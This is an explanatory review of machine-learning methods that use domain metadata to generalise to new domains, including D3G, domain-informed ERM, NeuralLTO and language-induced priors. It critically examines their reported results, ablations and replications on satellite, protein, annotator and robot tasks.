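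In the temperature tests, D3G's squared error was lower than pooled training's by 23% from north to south and 28% from east to west. Yao and colleagues randomly split the 24 states in the target half into 12 for validation and 12 for testing. Validating on these states makes it easier to choose suitable settings, although every method had this advantage. From east to west, D3G's lead over the best rival (0.026) was smaller than the standard deviation of its own score (0.063), so that win could be luck.

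FMoW-Asia is the only image test in the paper with entirely new regions. D3G beat pooled training by 2.1 points in the worst test domain, but this gain is hard to interpret because the pooled score had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Across all the test images, D3G averaged 37.7% and pooled training 35.5%, with standard deviations of half a point or less.

On the official FMoW split, D3G's gain in the worst region was larger, at 4.6 points, and well outside the random variation. But that test includes no new regions, so the result doesn't show that D3G can transfer to new regions.

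The protein tests are the strongest evidence for the method. ROC-AUC, the same measure as the AUC in the chest X-ray study, here measures how well a model separates molecules that bind from molecules that don't. On the two datasets, D3G beat pooled training by 4.6 and 5.3 points and the best rival by 3.3 and 3.7, and its standard deviations were 0.3 or less. The larger dataset has about 630 measurements per protein, so each head had a fair amount of data. To build the datasets, Yao and colleagues took a graph of known protein relations and dropped the proteins with few links, so the results may not carry over to a newly discovered protein that the databases contain little about.

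The paper's abstract reports an average relative improvement of 10.6% over the best earlier method, but the synthetic task raises this average. In the four tests on satellite images and proteins, the relative gain over the best competing method was 4% to 5%.

However, the "best rival" column sets a demanding comparison for D3G, because it shows the best of more than 20 methods, chosen after the results were known. The runner-up was different in every test. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, came second in the east-to-west temperature test but was barely better than guessing on proteins. D3G came first every time, but nobody could have known in advance which rival would do best.

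### Which parts of D3G help

Yao and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method. The scores below use the same measures as before.

| Version | FMoW-Asia | FMoW, official split | 140 proteins | 121 proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training with metadata | 26.05 | 34.87 | 74.11 | 71.91 |
| Separate heads, equal weights | 26.93 | 35.32 | 76.17 | 73.38 |
| Learned relations only | 21.18 | 36.41 | 77.09 | 75.57 |
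| Fixed relations only | 27.43 | 39.37 | 77.66 | 76.59 |
| Fixed and learned relations (full D3G) | 28.12 | 39.47 | 78.67 | 77.24 |
| A separate feature extractor per domain | 23.62 | 35.44 | 76.11 | 74.19 |
| Fine-tuning on reweighted data | 27.03 | 36.39 | 76.31 | 74.30 |
| D3G without metadata | 27.17 | 37.82 | 76.65 | 75.01 |
| D3G without domain labels | 25.46 | 36.06 | 74.94 | 73.38 |

Separate heads with equal weights beat pooled training in all four tests. On the 140 proteins, they account for 2.1 points of D3G's 4.6-point gain over pooled training, and weighting the heads by domain relations adds the other 2.5. On the official FMoW split, almost all of the gain comes from the relations.

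Most of the benefit of using relations comes from the fixed ones. For FMoW, these encode only whether two regions are neighbours, yet using them alone came within 0.1 points of the full method on the official split. Adding learned relations improved results by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

The paper's statement that learned relations on their own did worse than no relations is true only of FMoW-Asia, where they lowered accuracy from 26.93% to 21.18%. In the other three tests they did better than equal weights, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. A likely explanation is that FMoW-Asia has less data for learning similarity, with 28 pairs compared with 4,186 pairs from the 92 training proteins of the larger dataset. The official FMoW split has even fewer regions, but there the network doesn't have to estimate similarity for a region that was not in its training data.

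Yao and colleagues examined the relations that the full method learned between three countries in FMoW-Asia. In the fixed relations, Turkey, Syria and Saudi Arabia are equally close. Training weakened the links between Turkey and the other two, which they attribute to European influence on Turkish architecture. This explanation is plausible, but the example covers only three chosen countries, in the one dataset where using learned relations alone hurt performance.

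Giving each domain its own feature extractor as well as its own head made the results worse in every test, and on FMoW-Asia they fell below those of pooled training. Each separate extractor has to learn the features of satellite images from one country's data, whereas D3G trains a shared extractor on data from all the countries and keeps only the heads separate.

Fine-tuning a pooled model for each new domain, with more weight on examples from similar domains, achieved between a third and a half of D3G's gain over pooled training. Fine-tuning starts from the features learned in pooled training, and these may already lack some distinctions between domains.

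The last two rows give results with less information. Without metadata, Yao and colleagues measured the similarity of domains from the data, using optimal transport, which calculates how far one set of points would have to move to match another. This version kept more than half of D3G's gain and was slightly ahead of the best rival in all four tests. However, it needs inputs from the new domain, which D3G with metadata does not.

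A variant without domain labels grouped the training examples into as many clusters as there were domains and treated each cluster as a domain. It beat pooled training in three of the four tests but lost most of the gain from using domain labels. The hospital, country or protein that an example came from evidently carries information that clustering doesn't recover.

Yao and colleagues also added the fixed relations to three rival methods that, like D3G, have domain-specific parts, which helps to separate the effect of the relations from that of the rest of the method. On proteins, this raised the rivals' scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points. The best of the three reached 76.91 and 75.57, which roughly halved D3G's lead over its strongest rival. So a good part of D3G's advantage on proteins came from the database of protein interactions, which other methods can also use.

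### Independent tests of D3G

Two other groups have run D3G. Zhu and colleagues tested it on annotator and reviewer data and found that it did worse than a single model with metadata. Crasto and Rolf tested it on four image datasets, using the settings Yao and colleagues had used for satellite images.

The domains are continents in FMoW, urban and rural areas in PovertyMap and YFCC, and 14 biomes in iNat-Biomes. iNat-Biomes contains wildlife photographs of 8,142 species, and YFCC contains Flickr photographs from the United States in 100 classes. All four datasets test subpopulation shift, which D3G was not designed for, although PovertyMap's test countries are new.

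| Method | FMoW | PovertyMap | iNat-Biomes | YFCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 47.6 | 0.45 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| GroupDRO | 50.0 | 0.41 | 51.5 | 48.2 |
| D3G | 50.4 | 0.37 | 52.3 | 48.2 |

The figures are worst-group accuracy, except for PovertyMap, where they are correlations. D3G beat pooled training on FMoW by 2.8 points, about three times the standard error of the pooled score. But GroupDRO, which uses no metadata and has a single output, did almost as well. On PovertyMap, D3G scored 0.08 lower than pooled training, but the standard errors were 0.03 and 0.04, so this result is only suggestive. The differences on the other two datasets are too small to support any conclusion.

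The two datasets with an urban–rural split are a poor fit for D3G, for a reason that follows from its consistency loss. With two domains, the weighted average in that loss contains only one head, and its weight cancels:

$$\frac{a_{12}\,f^{(2)}(x)}{a_{12}}=f^{(2)}(x)$$

Under the published formula, the supposedly learned relations are therefore not actually learned, and the only remaining effect is to make the two heads more alike. Domains such as "urban" are also hard to describe by location, because towns and countryside alternate across the map.

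On iNat-Biomes, D3G raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 63.4%, but accuracy in the worst biome fell slightly. The size of the heads may partly explain the difference. Each head connects 2,048 features to 8,142 species, which takes 16.7 million weights, and 14 heads enlarge the model from 17 million parameters to 234 million. Tundra has only 762 training images. The consistency loss and the weighting let such a biome benefit from the others' data, but a head of that size can hardly learn much from 762 images alone.

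### Weights from the coordinates of each image

In Crasto and Rolf's version of D3G, the weights depend on the coordinates of each image instead of those of its domain. They calculate the weights using a location encoder, a network that turns a latitude and longitude into a longer list of numbers that other parts of the model can use more easily.

Crasto and Rolf mainly compared two encoders. WRAP takes the sine and cosine of each coordinate and passes these four numbers through a small network. The sines and cosines give similar values to longitudes such as 179° and −179°, which are numerically far apart but almost next to each other on the globe. Other researchers had already trained GeoCLIP to match Flickr photographs with the places where people took them, so its output contains some information about what places look like. Crasto and Rolf kept GeoCLIP fixed and trained a small network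 on top of it.

They also added a second task. A simple linear classifier has to predict the domain, such as the continent, from the encoder's output, and its loss joins the main one:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+0.2\,L_{\text{domain}}$$

This pushes the encoder to place locations from the same domain close together while still letting them differ. The classifier only helps with training, and the finished model doesn't need domain labels.

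The encoder's output can enter the main model in several ways, of which the study compares four. In the D3G version, the model compares the image's encoded location with each head's domain and weights the heads accordingly. Concatenation appends the encoded location to the image features and feeds both to one output layer. FiLM uses the location to rescale and shift each image feature. Geo Priors computes one set of class scores from the image and another from the location, then multiplies them. The table shows the worst-group scores with GeoCLIP and the domain-prediction loss:

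| Use of the location | FMoW | PovertyMap | iNat-Biomes | YFCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3G | **55.8** | 0.46 | 55.1 | 48.2 |
| Concatenation | 52.0 | 0.54 | **71.1** | **49.2** |
| FiLM | 51.7 | **0.57** | 49.8 | 46.2 |
| Geo Priors | 50.9 | – | 66.9 | 47.9 |

The changes raised D3G's score on FMoW from 50.4% to 55.8%, 4 points above the best score on the official leaderboard at the time. On the other three datasets, it scored well below another method that used the same location information.

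The gap is widest for wildlife, probably because most species live in a limited part of the world, so a location directly rules out many labels. Concatenation can learn where each species lives, while D3G can only mix 14 heads, one per biome. Deserts in Africa and Australia belong to the same biome but have few animals in common.

Crasto and Rolf don't explain why the best way of using the location differs between datasets. The best way doesn't seem to depend much on the encoder. With two more encoders, FiLM again did best on PovertyMap and concatenation again did best on iNat-Biomes.

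Separate experiments on FMoW tested which changes to D3G mattered. The worst-region score was 51.7% with a learned code for each continent and 4.1 points higher with continuous locations from GeoCLIP. The benefit of the domain-prediction loss is less certain. It raised the score by 1.8 points with GeoCLIP but lowered it by about 1 point with WRAP, and the standard errors are of similar size.

The domain-prediction loss may also have lowered average accuracy. Without it, D3G with GeoCLIP had an average accuracy of 70.0%, the highest FMoW average in the study, and 54.0% in the worst region. With it, the average was 66.6%, close to the 67.1% of pooled training, which supports the paper's statement that the average hardly suffers. But this average was 3.4 points lower than the same model's without the loss, while worst-region accuracy was only 1.8 points higher. Someone who cares about both scores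 might prefer the simpler model without the loss.

### Comparing the gains on FMoW

The only test that both papers share is FMoW's official split. Pooled training reached 34.9% in the worst region in the experiments of Yao and colleagues and 47.6% in those of Crasto and Rolf, which is 8 points above the first paper's score for D3G. The gap of almost 13 points between the pooled scores is much larger than the effect of D3G in either paper. It is probably due mainly to the starting network. Yao and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a standard image network with ordinary pretraining, while Crasto and Rolf fine-tuned a large version of CLIP.

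| | Yao and colleagues | Crasto and Rolf |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | DenseNet-121 | CLIP, large version |
| Passes through the training data | 60 | 5 |
| Metadata in pooled training | Yes | No |
| Pooled training, worst region | 34.9 | 47.6 |
| Plain D3G, worst region | 39.5 | 50.4 |
| Gain | 4.6 | 2.8 |

D3G's gain was smaller with the better network, just as other methods' gains shrank when Teterwak and colleagues strengthened the baseline in DomainBed. Two comparisons can't establish a trend, though, especially when the pooled models receive different inputs. In Crasto and Rolf's study, the closest equivalent to a pooled model with metadata is concatenation with WRAP and no domain-prediction loss, which scored 48.0% with a standard error of 2.0. Compared with that model, D3G's gain would be 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

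The modified version's 55.8% needs a similar adjustment, because GeoCLIP adds knowledge from a large collection of outside photographs, which plain pooled training lacks. Concatenation with GeoCLIP, again without the domain-prediction loss, reached 52.8%. Weighted heads beat that baseline by 3.0 points, compared with 8.2 points over plain pooled training.

### When the weights matter

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, tested the weighting more cleanly with a method related to D3G. Like D3G, it trains one classifier per training domain on shared features and combines the classifiers by similarity, but it calculates similarity from unlabelled images of the new domain instead of metadata. They compared these weights with equal weights while leaving the features and classifiers unchanged, so only the weighting can explain any difference in results.

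| Weights | FMoW, average accuracy | FMoW, worst region | Wildlife cameras, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (one classifier) | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Equal | 49.7 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Nearest domain only | 49.1 | 30.7 | 58.0 |
| By similarity | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.7 |

On FMoW, where the domains were years, similarity weighting added only half a point to the average and 1 point in the worst region. Satellite images change little from one year to the next, so it makes little difference which years get the most weight. Yao and colleagues gained 4 points in the worst region from fixed relations on the same dataset, but their metadata described regions, which differ far more than years do.

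The wildlife data come from camera traps at fixed locations, 64 of them in training. On these data, similarity weighting scored 17 points higher than an equal average. Each camera records a different background and mix of animals, and an equal average gives a camera in similar surroundings only 1/64 of the weight. Using only the nearest camera achieved most of the gain, but spreading the weight over several similar cameras did better still. This is consistent with the trade-off in D3G's theorem between how well the heads fit and how many are used.

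On wildlife cameras, similarity weighting improved accuracy by 19 points over pooled training, but macro F1, which counts rare and common species equally, was nearly the same (11.6 versus 11.2). The accuracy gain must therefore come mostly from common species. A classifier for one camera learns which animals usually pass it, and this helps it recognise the usual animals at a similar site but not the rare ones.

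## Giving the metadata to a single model

The simplest way to use domain metadata is to make them part of the input. A single network then receives each example together with the facts about its domain, and learns how the prediction depends on both. Zhu and colleagues call this domain-informed ERM (DI-ERM). Its objective is that of pooled training with one extra argument, the metadata m_i of domain i:

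$$\hat f_{\text{DI}}=\arg\min_f\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\big(f(x_{ij},m_i),\,y_{ij}\big)$$

Zhu and colleagues append the annotator's profile to each sentence as ordinary text and train a language model on the combined text. For images, they encode a short description of the image's style as a vector and append it to the image features. To predict for a new domain, the user supplies that domain's metadata and doesn't have to define how similar two domains are.

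The type of classifier limits what the metadata can do. A linear classifier gives label k the score

$$s_k(x,m)=w_k\cdot x+v_k\cdot m+b_k$$

All examples in a domain have the same m, so the middle term adds the same constant to a label's score throughout the domain. Such a classifier can learn that one annotator rarely chooses "very negative", but not that the annotator reads sarcasm differently. Learning that requires either a hidden layer after x and m are combined or a term that multiplies them.

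### One network or a thousand heads

D3G shares a feature extractor across domains but trains each head mainly on data from its own domain and neighbouring domains, whereas DI-ERM can use every example to train every weight.

This matters most when there are many small domains. In the annotator data that Zhu and colleagues use, 1,481 people supplied about 40 labels each, so a separate head for each person would have very few examples. DI-ERM trains one output layer on all 59,235 training labels. It can also combine evidence from people who share a trait. If 300 of the annotators were over 70, it could use about 12,000 labels to learn how people of that age rate sentences.

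Separate heads have the advantage when there are a few large domains. Suppose there are five countries with 100,000 images each. Every head has plenty of data, and with non-negative weights D3G's output for a sixth country lies between the outputs of the five heads. DI-ERM can learn the five rules equally well, but its training data contain only five metadata values, and many functions that match on those five differ on a sixth. The results on synthetic tasks fit this pattern, since metadata as an extra input worked much better with Cai and colleagues' 50 training domains than with Yao and colleagues' five.

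### The annotator experiment

Zhu and colleagues' most striking result comes from a dataset in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), created to study how software rates text about old age. The training texts are tweets, and the test texts come from blog posts about ageing. Four or five annotators rated each text from very negative to very positive, and they often disagreed. Each annotator's profile has 12 facts: age, race, Hispanic or Latino origin, where the person grew up, where they live now, region, income, education, employment, living situation, politics and gender.

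| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | 48.1 |
| CORAL | 48.4 |
| GroupDRO | 49.1 |
| Pooled training | 49.1 |
| D3G | 54.2 |
| Annotator embeddings | 64.6 |
| DI-ERM | 90.5 |

The annotator embeddings come from *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The network learns one list of numbers for each annotator and another that summarises the labels the annotator gave to other texts. It uses no demographic information.

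The test annotators were also in the training set, so the score of 90.5% does not show that a demographic profile almost determines how a person rates a sentence, as it would if they were new. Zhu and colleagues list 59,235 training items from 1,481 annotators and 1,419 test items from 878 annotators, or 60,654 items in total. (They call the items sentences, but they must be individual labels, since the dataset has only about 14,000 texts.) Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, count 60,654 labels by 1,481 annotators in the same dataset, so the 878 test annotators must be among the 1,481 in the training set. Deng and colleagues, who followed the original split, also say that the same annotators appear in both parts.

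The experiment therefore tests new texts from known annotators, and the 90.5% is not evidence of generalisation to new domains. Many of the 1,481 annotators probably have a unique profile, since twelve facts with only three possible answers each would allow 531,441 different profiles. The network can then use the profile to identify an annotator and learn how that person rates texts, without learning anything about people of that age or region.

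Knowing who the annotator is helps a lot in predicting ratings in this dataset. Deng and colleagues found that always predicting an annotator's most frequent rating, without reading the text, was right 49.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the language model BERT when it received only the text.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested the name-tag explanation directly. They combined this dataset with four others, on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations, and trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. They gave the model the text either alone or with one of three additions: the annotator's age, gender, race and education; an arbitrary identification number; or both. They repeated each experiment 30 times with different random seeds.

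For annotators in the training data, the four facts improved predictions in all five tasks. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the facts to the number made no substantial difference. For annotators absent from the training data, the facts gave a negligible gain over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then split the known annotators by how common their demographic profiles were. The demographic facts helped most for annotators with a unique profile. They brought no consistent or substantial gain for annotators with a common profile, although a real link between demographics and ratings should have helped there too.

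This is strong evidence against crediting the 90.5% to demographic metadata, but DI-ERM could still help with new annotators. The other eight facts, such as politics and region, may better predict how a person reads a text. Testing this would require rerunning DI-ERM with whole annotators held out.

Deng and colleagues tested on held-out annotators, but did not use demographic facts. Adding both types of embedding to the text raised BERT's accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6% on known annotators, but lowered it from 43.9% to 37.9% on new ones.

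The overlap doesn't explain why DI-ERM did so much better than the annotator embeddings. Those embeddings already distinguish every annotator, and a profile can't contain more information than the person's identity. Part of the difference may come from training, since Zhu and colleagues made ten passes through the data, while Deng and colleagues made three at a lower learning rate. The high score doesn't depend on fine-tuning BERT. With fixed features from two other language models, a small network that received the profile reached 78.5% and 83.4%. Adding the profile to a linear classifier gained less than one point in both cases.

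The overlap also makes the comparison unfair to D3G. D3G's published formula averages over all the heads even when the annotator is known, so the other 1,480 heads can outweigh the annotator's own. DI-ERM has no such restriction and can fit each known annotator closely.

### New reviewers and new picture styles

Zhu and colleagues' test on Amazon reviews does use new domains. The task is to predict a reviewer's star rating from the text of a review, and none of the 1,334 test reviewers appear in training. The metadata are 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. All three methods below use the same language model:

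| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72.2 | 55.1 |
| D3G | 71.8 | 54.7 |
| DI-ERM | 73.4 | 56.4 |

DI-ERM's gains over pooled training, 1.2 and 1.3 points, are hard to distinguish from chance because the pooled scores varied by 1.1 and 0.8 points over three runs. But the average score also rose in all four comparisons with fixed features, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, which makes a small real gain more likely. Summarising a reviewer's texts with a learned network did no better than taking a plain average.

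The extra reviews might help for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's habits, such as giving the model more examples of how people write about products. A control that used 20 reviews by somebody else would show how much of the gain depends on the reviews coming from the same reviewer.

Zhu and colleagues chose PACS as a case where metadata should not be needed, because the right label for a picture doesn't depend on its style. They described each style in a few words, such as "a pencil sketch", and trained linear classifiers on fixed image features. The table gives average accuracy over the four held-out styles:

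| Image network | Pooled training | DI-ERM |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| CLIP, large | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| DINOv3, medium | 91.3 | 94.0 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4 | 96.2 |

In each family, the large network gained less than the small one, as the theory predicts, and the large CLIP model gained nothing. The medium DINOv3 network was an exception to the steady decline in gain with network size. Most of its gain came from one style, photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8%.

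The classifier is linear, so the description of the held-out style only makes some kinds of object more or less likely in all pictures of that style. These gains therefore can't come from learning how to interpret a new style, though having the descriptions during training may also help the classifier learn better weights for the image features.

### Generating a predictor from a description

Instead of adding the description to the input, a network can use it to produce the weights of a predictor. Yongxin Yang and Timothy Hospedales proposed this in the mid-2010s under the name zero-shot domain adaptation. In its simplest form, a learned matrix W turns a domain's descriptor z, a list of numbers, into the weights of a linear model:

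$$w(z)=Wz \qquad\qquad \hat y=x\cdot Wz$$

The result is still a single function of the input and the metadata, but it multiplies the two, which a linear classifier on the combined list can't do. W has one entry for each pair of an input feature and a descriptor number, so 768 features and 12 descriptor numbers give 9,216 entries, however many domains there are.

The simple form requires the right weights to change linearly with the descriptor. Suppose each domain is a rotated copy of the same two groups of points, and the descriptor is the rotation angle. The direction of the best dividing line depends on the sine and cosine of that angle, so multiplying the angle by a matrix would not produce the right weights.

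Cai and colleagues developed a more flexible version for domains that differ continuously in several ways, and named it the neural Lie transport operator (NeuralLTO). Lie groups are families of continuous transformations, such as rotations. The method learns how to change the predictor of one domain into that of another:

1. Give each training domain its own weights for the last layers of the network, and compress them into a code of 32 numbers.
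2. Take two domains with similar descriptors, i and j, and calculate the difference between the descriptors.
3. Transform the code of domain i by an amount that depends on the difference.
4. Turn the new code back into weights, and train the system so that they suit domain j.

For a new domain, the method starts from the training domain with the closest descriptor and applies the same transformation. With d numbers in the descriptor, the third step is

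$$e_j=\exp\!\big((z_j^1-z_i^1)\,V^1(z_i)\big)\cdots\exp\!\big((z_j^d-z_i^d)\,V^d(z_i)\big)\,e_i$$

where e_i is the code of domain i, and a network computes one matrix V for each descriptor number. The matrix exponential turns a rate of change into a total change. For example, if V is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), then exp(tV) rotates a pair of numbers by the angle t. If the two descriptors are equal, the code stays the same.

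The mathematical argument for the method is incomplete. Cai and colleagues want a change from domain i to j and then to k to give the same result as a direct change from i to k. The formula doesn't ensure this, because V depends on the starting domain. Their proof that the best weights form a smooth surface also assumes that a predictor's behaviour determines its weights, but reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing its behaviour.

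They compared NeuralLTO with pooled training, with a model that takes the descriptor as an extra input (essentially DI-ERM), and with up to 13 other methods. The figures are percentages of wrong predictions, except for traffic, where they are average absolute errors.

| Task | Descriptor | Pooled training | Descriptor as input | Best rival | NeuralLTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | Scale, rotation | 34.7 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 3.2 |
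| Handwritten digits | Rotation, colour, covered area | 31.8 | 31.7 | 26.3 | 9.5 |
| Satellite images | Climate of the country | 37.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 | 35.9 |
| Subject of a paper from its title | Facts about the publisher | 35.6 | 38.1 | 35.3 | 34.7 |
| Yearbook portraits | Year | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Taxi traffic in Beijing | Types of places in the area | 16.4 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.1 |

The gains are largest for the crescents and digits, where Cai and colleagues created the domains by changing exactly the quantities in the descriptor. Climate is only loosely related to how a type of building looks from above, and NeuralLTO with climate metadata reduced the error by 1.2 points compared with pooled training.

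The results in the extra-input column are a reason for caution about DI-ERM. Giving the network the descriptor made it 1.0 points worse than pooled training on satellite images and 2.5 points worse on paper titles. With only 50 training countries and 40 training publishers, the network may have learned accidental links between descriptors and labels. Unlike the annotator experiment, these tests used domains absent from training.

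The transformation also matters. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network that predicts one code from another, the error rose from 3.2% to 13.3% on the crescents and from 35.9% to 42.1% on the satellite images, where it was 5 points higher than with pooled training. A generated predictor can therefore fail badly if the generator has too much freedom.

### Describing only the new domain

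The methods described so far need the same kind of metadata for every domain. Old datasets often lack this metadata, but an engineer or doctor can usually describe the new case. *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Zhou and Al Kontar, 2026) therefore uses a written description of only the new domain. The method also needs a small labelled sample from that domain, so it is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

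A large language model first judges which old domains are relevant. It receives the description and the raw data of a few old domains, and chooses the best match or "none". After many such questions about different subsets, the method fits a probability π_k that domain k is relevant. This is the language-induced prior. The method then updates it with the data:

$$w_k=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(\text{data}_k\mid\text{relevant})}{p(\text{data}_k\mid\text{irrelevant})}+\log\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k}\right)$$

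Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns the sum into a weight between 0 and 1. The first term measures how well the current model of the new domain fits the old domain's data. If this term is −1, a prior of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.77 and a prior of 0.5 gives 0.27. If it is −10, both weights are below 0.001, so strong evidence outweighs the description.

For simple models, the method then averages the estimates from all domains, where N is the number of examples and domain 0 is the new one:

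$$\theta=\frac{N_0\hat\theta_0+\sum_k w_kN_k\hat\theta_k}{N_0+\sum_k w_kN_k}$$

Suppose four measurements from the new domain average 12, and 200 from an old domain average 10. The estimate is 10.05 if each old measurement has a weight of 0.77, and 11.9 if the weight is 0.001. The method recalculates the weights and the estimate in turn until both stop changing. In the first rounds it relies mostly on the prior, because the estimate from a small sample is too noisy to weight the old domains reliably.

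Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft engines, with each engine as a domain. The task was to predict how an engine's core speed would change, given the start of its record and the full records of 99 other engines. The description said that the aircraft operated in a desert and that abrasive dust had damaged the compressor. Including it significantly reduced the error when the method had data for between 10% and 50% of the engine's life. However, Chen and colleagues chose target engines whose core speed rises quickly and wrote the description to hint at this, so the test shows that a helpful description can reduce the error but doesn't measure how helpful real descriptions are.

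### When the metadata are wrong

A single model with metadata applies whatever rule the metadata point to. Take the two annotator groups from the theory section, who give opposite labels to 40% of the sentences. The best classifier that knows the group has an error of 10%, and the best one without metadata has an error of 26%. If a share q of the new annotators have the wrong group on record, the informed classifier's error becomes

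$$0.10+0.32\,q$$

On average, it still beats pooled training as long as fewer than half of the records are wrong, but the error is 42% for people whose records are wrong.

Irrelevant metadata cause a different problem, because the model can mistake an accidental pattern for a real one. When Cai and colleagues added up to five random numbers to the crescents' descriptor, NeuralLTO's error rose above 30%, close to that of pooled training. The error rose much less with their gate, which multiplies each number in the descriptor by a learned factor and can shrink useless ones towards zero. On the satellite images, removing the gate raised the error from 35.9% to 42.8%.

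Chen and colleagues encountered a wrong prior by accident. In a simulation, a one-legged hopping robot had to move under the gravity of Venus, 8.87 m/s². The old domains were ten simulations with gravities from 1 to 10 m/s², and the description said that the robot was on a planet with gravity like that of Venus. One language model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced a useful prior. Another, Gemini 3 Flash, made reasoning errors and preferred a gravity of 7 to the closer values of 8, 9 and 10. The table shows the robot's average score, where higher is better, for different numbers of recorded steps from the new planet:

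| Steps from the new planet | Prior from Claude | Prior from Gemini | No description | All domains pooled | New planet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,686 | 1,702 | 1,190 | 1,209 | 64 |
| 256 | 2,584 | 1,754 | 1,723 | 1,214 | 105 |
| 512 | 2,650 | 1,767 | 2,646 | 1,256 | 107 |
| 1,024 | 2,653 | 2,687 | 2,692 | 1,221 | 143 |

With 64 steps, even the wrong prior was better than none, because a gravity of 7 is closer to the truth than most of the alternatives. With 512 steps, it was worse than none, because the method without a description already estimated gravity at 9, while the wrong prior kept the estimate at 7. By 1,024 steps, the data outweighed the wrong prior.

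Chen and colleagues also prove that, under any prior, the estimate approaches the truth as the sample from the new domain grows. They hold the size of the old datasets fixed, so the new data eventually outweigh them whatever the prior is. The guarantee is weak in practice because people turn to this method when they have little new data.

### When the metadata are missing or unfamiliar

DI-ERM has no built-in way to handle missing metadata, but a developer can hide the metadata of some training examples so that the network also learns to predict without it. Without a description, the language-induced prior method gives every old domain the same prior and relies on the labelled sample. For the hopping robot, the lack of a description lowered the score by more than half with 64 steps and made no difference with 512.

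To test partly missing descriptors, Cai and colleagues encoded the crescents' scale and rotation in eight numbers and then deleted up to seven of them. NeuralLTO failed when it learned changes between arbitrary pairs of domains. Its error grew more slowly when it learned only changes between close neighbours, since a missing factor is less likely to differ much between them. The test may be milder than it sounds, because if each of the eight numbers is a different linear mixture of scale and rotation, any two are enough to recover both, and no information is lost until the seventh deletion.

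Descriptors outside the training range are harder to handle, because the data no longer determine the answer. Of Cai and colleagues' six tests, only the yearbook task was designed to test this. It uses portraits from 40 years between 1930 and 2013, with the first 28 for training and the last 12 for testing. Giving the model the year as an extra input reduced the error from 8.6% to 7.4%, and NeuralLTO reduced it to 4.8%. Using a model fine-tuned for the closest training year raised the error to 11.0%. Extrapolating the trend evidently worked better here than reusing the model for the last known year.

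That success depends on the trend continuing. NeuralLTO's exponential can make small errors grow quickly with distance. For example, a part of the code that doubles with each unit of the descriptor is 1,024 times as large after ten units. DI-ERM doesn't impose a trend, so its behaviour far from the training range depends on the network's design and randomness in training.

The language-induced prior can't extrapolate, because it only chooses among old domains. If none of them resembles the new one, the language model can output "none", and the method then uses only the new sample. This avoids borrowing the wrong data, but the robot trained only on the new planet scored just 342 after 4,096 steps.

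## Inferring the domain when there is no metadata

Even when a new domain has no metadata, its unlabelled inputs can show what kind of domain it is. Blanchard and two colleagues proposed using them this way in 2011 for sorting blood cells, and Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues developed the theory in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017).

A laboratory machine measures several physical and chemical properties of every cell in a patient's blood sample. Before diagnosing leukaemia, a pathologist must pick out the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, by drawing boundaries on plots of the whole sample. The measurements vary from patient to patient, so each patient is a domain. The pathologist can still place the boundaries for a new patient because the plots show where that patient's groups of cells lie.

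### Using other inputs from the same domain

The predictor of Blanchard and colleagues likewise receives the whole sample along with the cell x:

$$\hat y=f(\hat P_X,\,x)$$

Here P̂_X is the observed distribution of inputs in the domain. The method is called marginal transfer learning because statisticians call this a marginal distribution. Its training objective is the same as DI-ERM's, except that it uses the domain's inputs in place of the metadata and adds a penalty on complicated functions.

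The function is a weighted sum over the training cells. The influence of each one depends on a product of two similarities, one between distributions and one between cells:

$$k\big((P_1,x_1),(P_2,x_2)\big)=k_P(P_1,P_2)\;k_X(x_1,x_2)$$

If two cells have a similarity of 0.8, multiplying it by the similarity between their patients gives 0.72 when the patients' similarity is 0.9 and 0.08 when it is 0.1. As in D3G, more similar domains get more weight, but here the similarity comes from the inputs.

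Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best function of this kind is as accurate in each domain as a classifier that knows the domain's label rule, provided the distribution of inputs determines that rule. This condition is plausible for blood cells, since the pathologist sees only the inputs, but not for annotators who all label the same sentences, because their input distributions are identical.

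Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train a neural network to make use of a batch of K unlabelled inputs. Their method, ARM, has a prediction network g with weights θ and an adaptation function h, which changes those weights after receiving the batch:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_d\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),\,y_k\big)\right]\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$$

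The symbol φ stands for the settings of h, which also have to be learned. Each training step imitates the arrival of a new domain:

1. Pick a training domain at random and draw K labelled examples from it.
2. Give h the inputs without their labels, and let it change the weights.
3. Predict the K labels with the changed weights and compute the loss.
4. Update both θ and φ to reduce that loss.

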